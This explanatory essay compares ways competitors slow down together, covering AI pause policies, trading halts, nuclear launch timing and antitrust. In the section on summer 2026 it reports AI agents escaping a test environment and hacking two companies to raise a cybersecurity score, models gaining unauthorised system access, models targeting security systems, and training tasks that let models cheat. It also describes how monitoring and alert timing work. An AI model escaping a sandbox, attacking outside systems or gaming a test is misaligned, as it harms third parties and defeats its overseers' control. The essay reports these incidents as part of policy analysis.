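In their commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the research group GovAI say they think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adopting the new policy's regular risk reports. If the problem is that no company can act alone, they think Anthropic should push harder for regulation. But the loss of the pledge worried them less than it did others, because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and a footnote in the old policy let it relax its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

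Other critics were more concerned about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he thinks it better to admit this than to break them silently. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, responds to this kind of complaint in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, but concedes that people could easily have got a different impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post says that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

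Anthropic's argument is plausible, but the company has a financial interest in believing it. It also judges for itself whether its rivals are careful enough to trigger its duty to delay. If every developer reasoned this way, each could cite the others as its reason to go ahead.

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and safety. It did so without waiting for its rivals to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive accepts that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom (Amodei, 2026). He argues that a careful company can counteract this because recruits and customers who favour it put pressure on other companies to copy it. He still considers a complete halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

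Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on "costly delays" in launching models. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* reports that the company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. That is weak evidence that caution pays, because unconfirmed rumours of a breakthrough at Anthropic had spread over the same weekend.

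The delay is evidence against the strictest version of the game, in which no firm ever keeps a safeguard that its rivals might drop. But Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are often a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. Anthropic could therefore expect to stay near the front after a six-week delay. The old pledge could have required it to stop until the safeguards were ready, which might have given competitors time to overtake it.

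## How can competitors slow down together?

Suppose one AI developer is three months ahead of its only rival. If it pauses alone for six weeks to add safeguards, it gives up about half its lead. If both pause for that long, the first is still three months ahead, and both have had time to add safeguards. When a pause binds everyone, each competitor can therefore lose much less ground than it would by pausing alone.

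An equal pause doesn't always preserve everyone's position, though. The second developer might spend the six weeks copying what the first has published, or run out of money. Both would also lose ground to any rival outside the agreement. A pause helps only if people use the time to reconsider their plans or make them safer.

### The race to trade first

On most stock exchanges, a computer handles orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a trading firm offers to sell a share for £10.00, and news then makes the share worth £10.01. The firm tries to cancel its offer while nine others try to buy at the old price. If all ten are equally fast, the firm cancels in time once in ten attempts. It recovers its losses by charging ordinary investors slightly more. Each firm can improve its odds by buying a faster connection, but if all ten double their speed, the odds stay the same. According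 to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), more competition only raised the speed a firm needed to win.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured these races using exchange records that include failed orders, and so show who lost. They found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100, London's index of large companies. Races typically lasted five to ten millionths of a second and made up about 20% of trading volume. The average race was worth very little, but together the races cost investors about £5 for every £100,000 traded. Extrapolating from the British data, Aquilina and colleagues estimated that around $5 billion a year is at stake in stock markets worldwide.

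*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes that exchanges collect orders and match them in batches, for example every tenth of a second, with one price for every trade in a batch. In the example, the firm's cancellation would count even if it were the last message to arrive before the batch closed. Buyers who wanted the same share would have to outbid each other. A trader who was ten microseconds (millionths of a second) faster would gain only if the news arrived just before the deadline, so that her order got in and a rival's didn't. That would happen about one time in 10,000, because a tenth of a second contains 10,000 such intervals.

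Major exchanges haven't replaced continuous trading with batches. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes European batch auctions that run alongside continuous trading, and an American exchange, IEX, that delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds. Traders can avoid either by trading elsewhere. Some have good reason to avoid batching, because it makes everyone wait, including traders harmed by delay, as *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) points out. Exchanges also make money by selling fast connections.

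None of these delays is long enough for a person to think. People take about a fifth of a second just to react to a light, twice as long as the proposed batch interval. Batching changes what the machines compete on, which may be worth doing, but it doesn't bring back human judgement.

Batching may not prevent crashes either. In a letter to the American futures regulator, Budish and colleagues argued that batching would make it easier to trade large amounts without moving the price, and so make small crashes less likely. But the model in *From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (2015) suggests that short batches would steady prices only for very small trades. To make much difference, an exchange would have to wait an hour or so between auctions, and traders would probably trade elsewhere in the meantime.

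### Stopping the market

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an American firm used an algorithm to sell about $4 billion of E-Mini futures, contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. Traders were already nervous, and prices plunged within minutes. At 2:45:28 pm, an automatic safeguard at the CME exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. According to the official report, quoted by Drum (2010), prices stabilised when trading resumed.

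CME Group (2010) credits the pause with the recovery, because it let traders enter, change or cancel orders. The timing supports this, but nobody knows what prices would have done without the pause, and CME has an interest in praising its own safeguard. The original seller doesn't seem to have used the five seconds to reconsider, since FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the seller's algorithm kept selling until 2:51. The pause covered only the futures, while a second crisis was starting in individual shares, some of which soon traded for a penny.

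A five-second pause is long enough for algorithms and a few alert traders to reset their orders, but too short to find out why prices are falling. An advisory committee later concluded that the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

American stock exchanges also have longer halts. If the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, all share trading stops for 15 minutes, and it stops again at 13%. At 20% the market closes for the day. In 15 minutes, people can read the news, phone a colleague and switch off a faulty algorithm. The halt covers every American exchange, so traders can't avoid it by moving to another one.

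However, an approaching trading halt can make people sell faster, because they fear getting stuck with their shares. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when prices fell 5% and closed the market for the day when they fell 7%. On 7 January, prices hit the first limit within about 15 minutes of opening, and the second within a few minutes of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four days of trading. Bad economic news may have caused much of the fall, but the two limits were so close together that anyone who wanted to sell had to hurry.

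### Minutes to decide on a nuclear launch

A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine could take less than 15 minutes. Staff would first have to detect the launch, check for errors and reach the president. The president might then have only a few minutes to decide whether to launch land-based missiles before the attack destroyed them.

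A few minutes can be enough for useful judgement. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. He was right, but he couldn't be sure, and another officer might have passed the warning on.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a political commitment without inspections. It also sets no minimum time for the decision, so a president who approved a computer's recommendation within two minutes would technically comply.

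A state could gain time by deciding never to launch on a warning alone. It would rely on submarines, which could survive an attack and retaliate hours or days later. States could also store warheads away from their missiles, so that nobody could launch quickly.

The main objection concerns deterrence. If a state needs a day to get its missiles ready, an enemy might try to destroy them first. In a crisis, both sides might rush to put their warheads back, and each could mistake the other's rush for preparation for an attack. The objection is weaker against a policy of waiting, because the missiles stay ready and the submarines can still retaliate, provided orders still reach them after an attack.

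A policy of waiting is useful even if only one side adopts it, because that side becomes less likely to start a war by mistake. But its rival can't verify the policy. Inspectors could verify that warheads are in storage on land, but checking submarines at sea could give away their positions.

### What AI companies did in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

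OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It paused its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

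OpenAI mainly used the time to add safeguards. It separated risky work more strictly from the internet and extended its automated monitoring. If the monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible default because the activity stops if staff are still unsure. But OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes to issue an alert, so an agent could keep working for an hour after the system first detects a problem.

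The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, so a rival that skipped it would save money. OpenAI reports that in a test based on the Hugging Face attack, an earlier model targeted the surrounding security systems in 56% of attempts, while its new model, Astra, never did. This was the company's own test of one kind of misbehaviour, and it doesn't show how much the pause contributed to the improvement.

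Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning. For its own tests, it built software that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person.

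Anthropic had also frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month in April, because it was producing them faster than it could check them. A person had to judge every task the software flagged. During the freeze, the company rebuilt its review process, and the staff responsible for each task tested and repaired it. The company flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as letting a model cheat, and returned them to use only after fixing them. But people sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so adding reviewers would not have been enough.

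The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job. Criteria like these are better than a fixed end date if the aim is to finish the safeguards, though they make the cost harder to predict.

Each company decided for itself what to pause and when to resume. In mid-August, while OpenAI was holding back its largest run, Anthropic said its own most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI therefore had no assurance that its main rival would wait.

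The table compares the delays in the three fields.

| Delay | Who imposes it | Length | Use of the time | Who can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch auctions | An exchange | A fraction of a second | Machines compete on price | Anyone who trades elsewhere |
| CME's pause in 2010 | An exchange | 5 seconds | Traders and machines reset orders | Traders in other markets |
| American market-wide halt | Regulators and exchanges | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day | People can judge | Traders in foreign markets |
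| Not launching on a warning (proposal) | Each nuclear state | Hours or days | People can judge | Any state that doesn't adopt it |
| OpenAI's training pause | OpenAI | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | Mostly adding safeguards | Every rival |
| Anthropic's April freeze | Anthropic | About a month | Judging and repairing training tasks | Every rival |

### Proposals for a common pace

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They want the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*). According to Fortune (2026), they asked for tools to use if a slowdown becomes necessary, so someone could sign without wanting to slow down yet.

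Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was among the signatories. He went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He believes that with today's models, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

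Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, as some banks do with regulators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law requires it. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and has since begun working with such evaluators. In November, he also called for legislation with risk assessments, audits and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development.

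The American government has so far chosen a voluntary accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Board committees are also due to review compliance by the January date. None of these milestones limits how fast a company can train or release models.

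President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto Romero recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back. If everyone pauses for a year, whoever is ahead stays ahead, so the countries and companies behind have less reason to agree. Amodei also wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, which makes the offer even less attractive to China.

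Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition is dangerous but objects to letting the companies set the pace, noting that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a good reason for someone else to write the rules, even if Amodei is right about the danger. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that even the best safety practices Anthropic hopes its rivals will copy are "woefully inadequate", so a race to adopt them would not make up for a faster race to build powerful AI.

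### Choosing an instrument

Competitors can slow down together in several ways, which the table summarises.

| Instrument | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Common rule | Everyone must meet the same standard or wait the same time | It takes time to pass and stops at the border |
| Liability | Firms pay for the harm they cause, so haste costs them more | A firm can't pay for harm larger than its assets |
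| Inspection | Outsiders check whether firms do what they promised | It finds cheating but needs something else to punish it |
| Agreed pause | Competitors all stop when an agreed event occurs | Any of them can leave |

Liability leaves each firm free to choose its own speed, which is useful when the harm is modest and easy to trace. It works less well for disasters, and would be useless after a nuclear war. Amodei warns of AI agents that could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A developer worth $50 billion that caused $500 billion in damage could pay at most a tenth of it, so it would have too little reason to be careful.

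In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose an agreed pause that starts when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Its developer would pause certain work, and other developers would hear about the result and pause related work. The pauses would last until suitable precautions were in place. Agreeing on the trigger in advance saves competitors from negotiating during a crisis. But a developer that expects a failed test to stop its work has a reason to test less thoroughly, so independent evaluators would need to run the tests.

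Competition law is an obstacle to agreed pauses, because an agreement between rivals to release products later may look like a cartel's agreement to produce less. In September 2026, AI users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally coordinated a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). In late October, SpaceXAI was still trying to separate its case and move it to arbitration (Koenig, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, 2026).

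AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former officials are sceptical, partly because they think existing law already allows genuine cooperation on safety. A 2014 cybersecurity policy generally lets companies share technical details of threats, but it doesn't settle whether they can agree on the pace of development or on release dates. A law that made every developer wait would largely avoid the problem, because the companies wouldn't need to agree with each other.

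Verification is much easier in trading than in the other two fields. An exchange receives every order, so it can enforce its own halt. An AI developer could stop releasing models while continuing its research, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk expects something like this. The summer's incidents happened during tests, so keeping models from customers wouldn't have prevented them. Evaluators inside a company could check what it is training, but they might still miss dangerous behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks didn't reveal how badly its models could behave.

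For AI, a common rule backed by inspection therefore looks stronger than a voluntary pause, but it still wouldn't cover developers in countries that don't adopt it. How much this matters depends on how far behind they are. If foreign rivals are at least six months behind, as Amodei believes, American companies could pause for three months and still be ahead. A pause of several years would need those rivals to join.

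Delay also harms people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose a three-month pause delays a medical advance that would save 12,000 lives a year, so 3,000 more people die. To save more lives than that on average, the pause would have to lower the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people by more than 0.3 percentage points. Nobody can estimate precisely how much a pause would lower that chance, but a pause used to complete specific safeguards is more likely to lower it enough than one that simply waits for a date.
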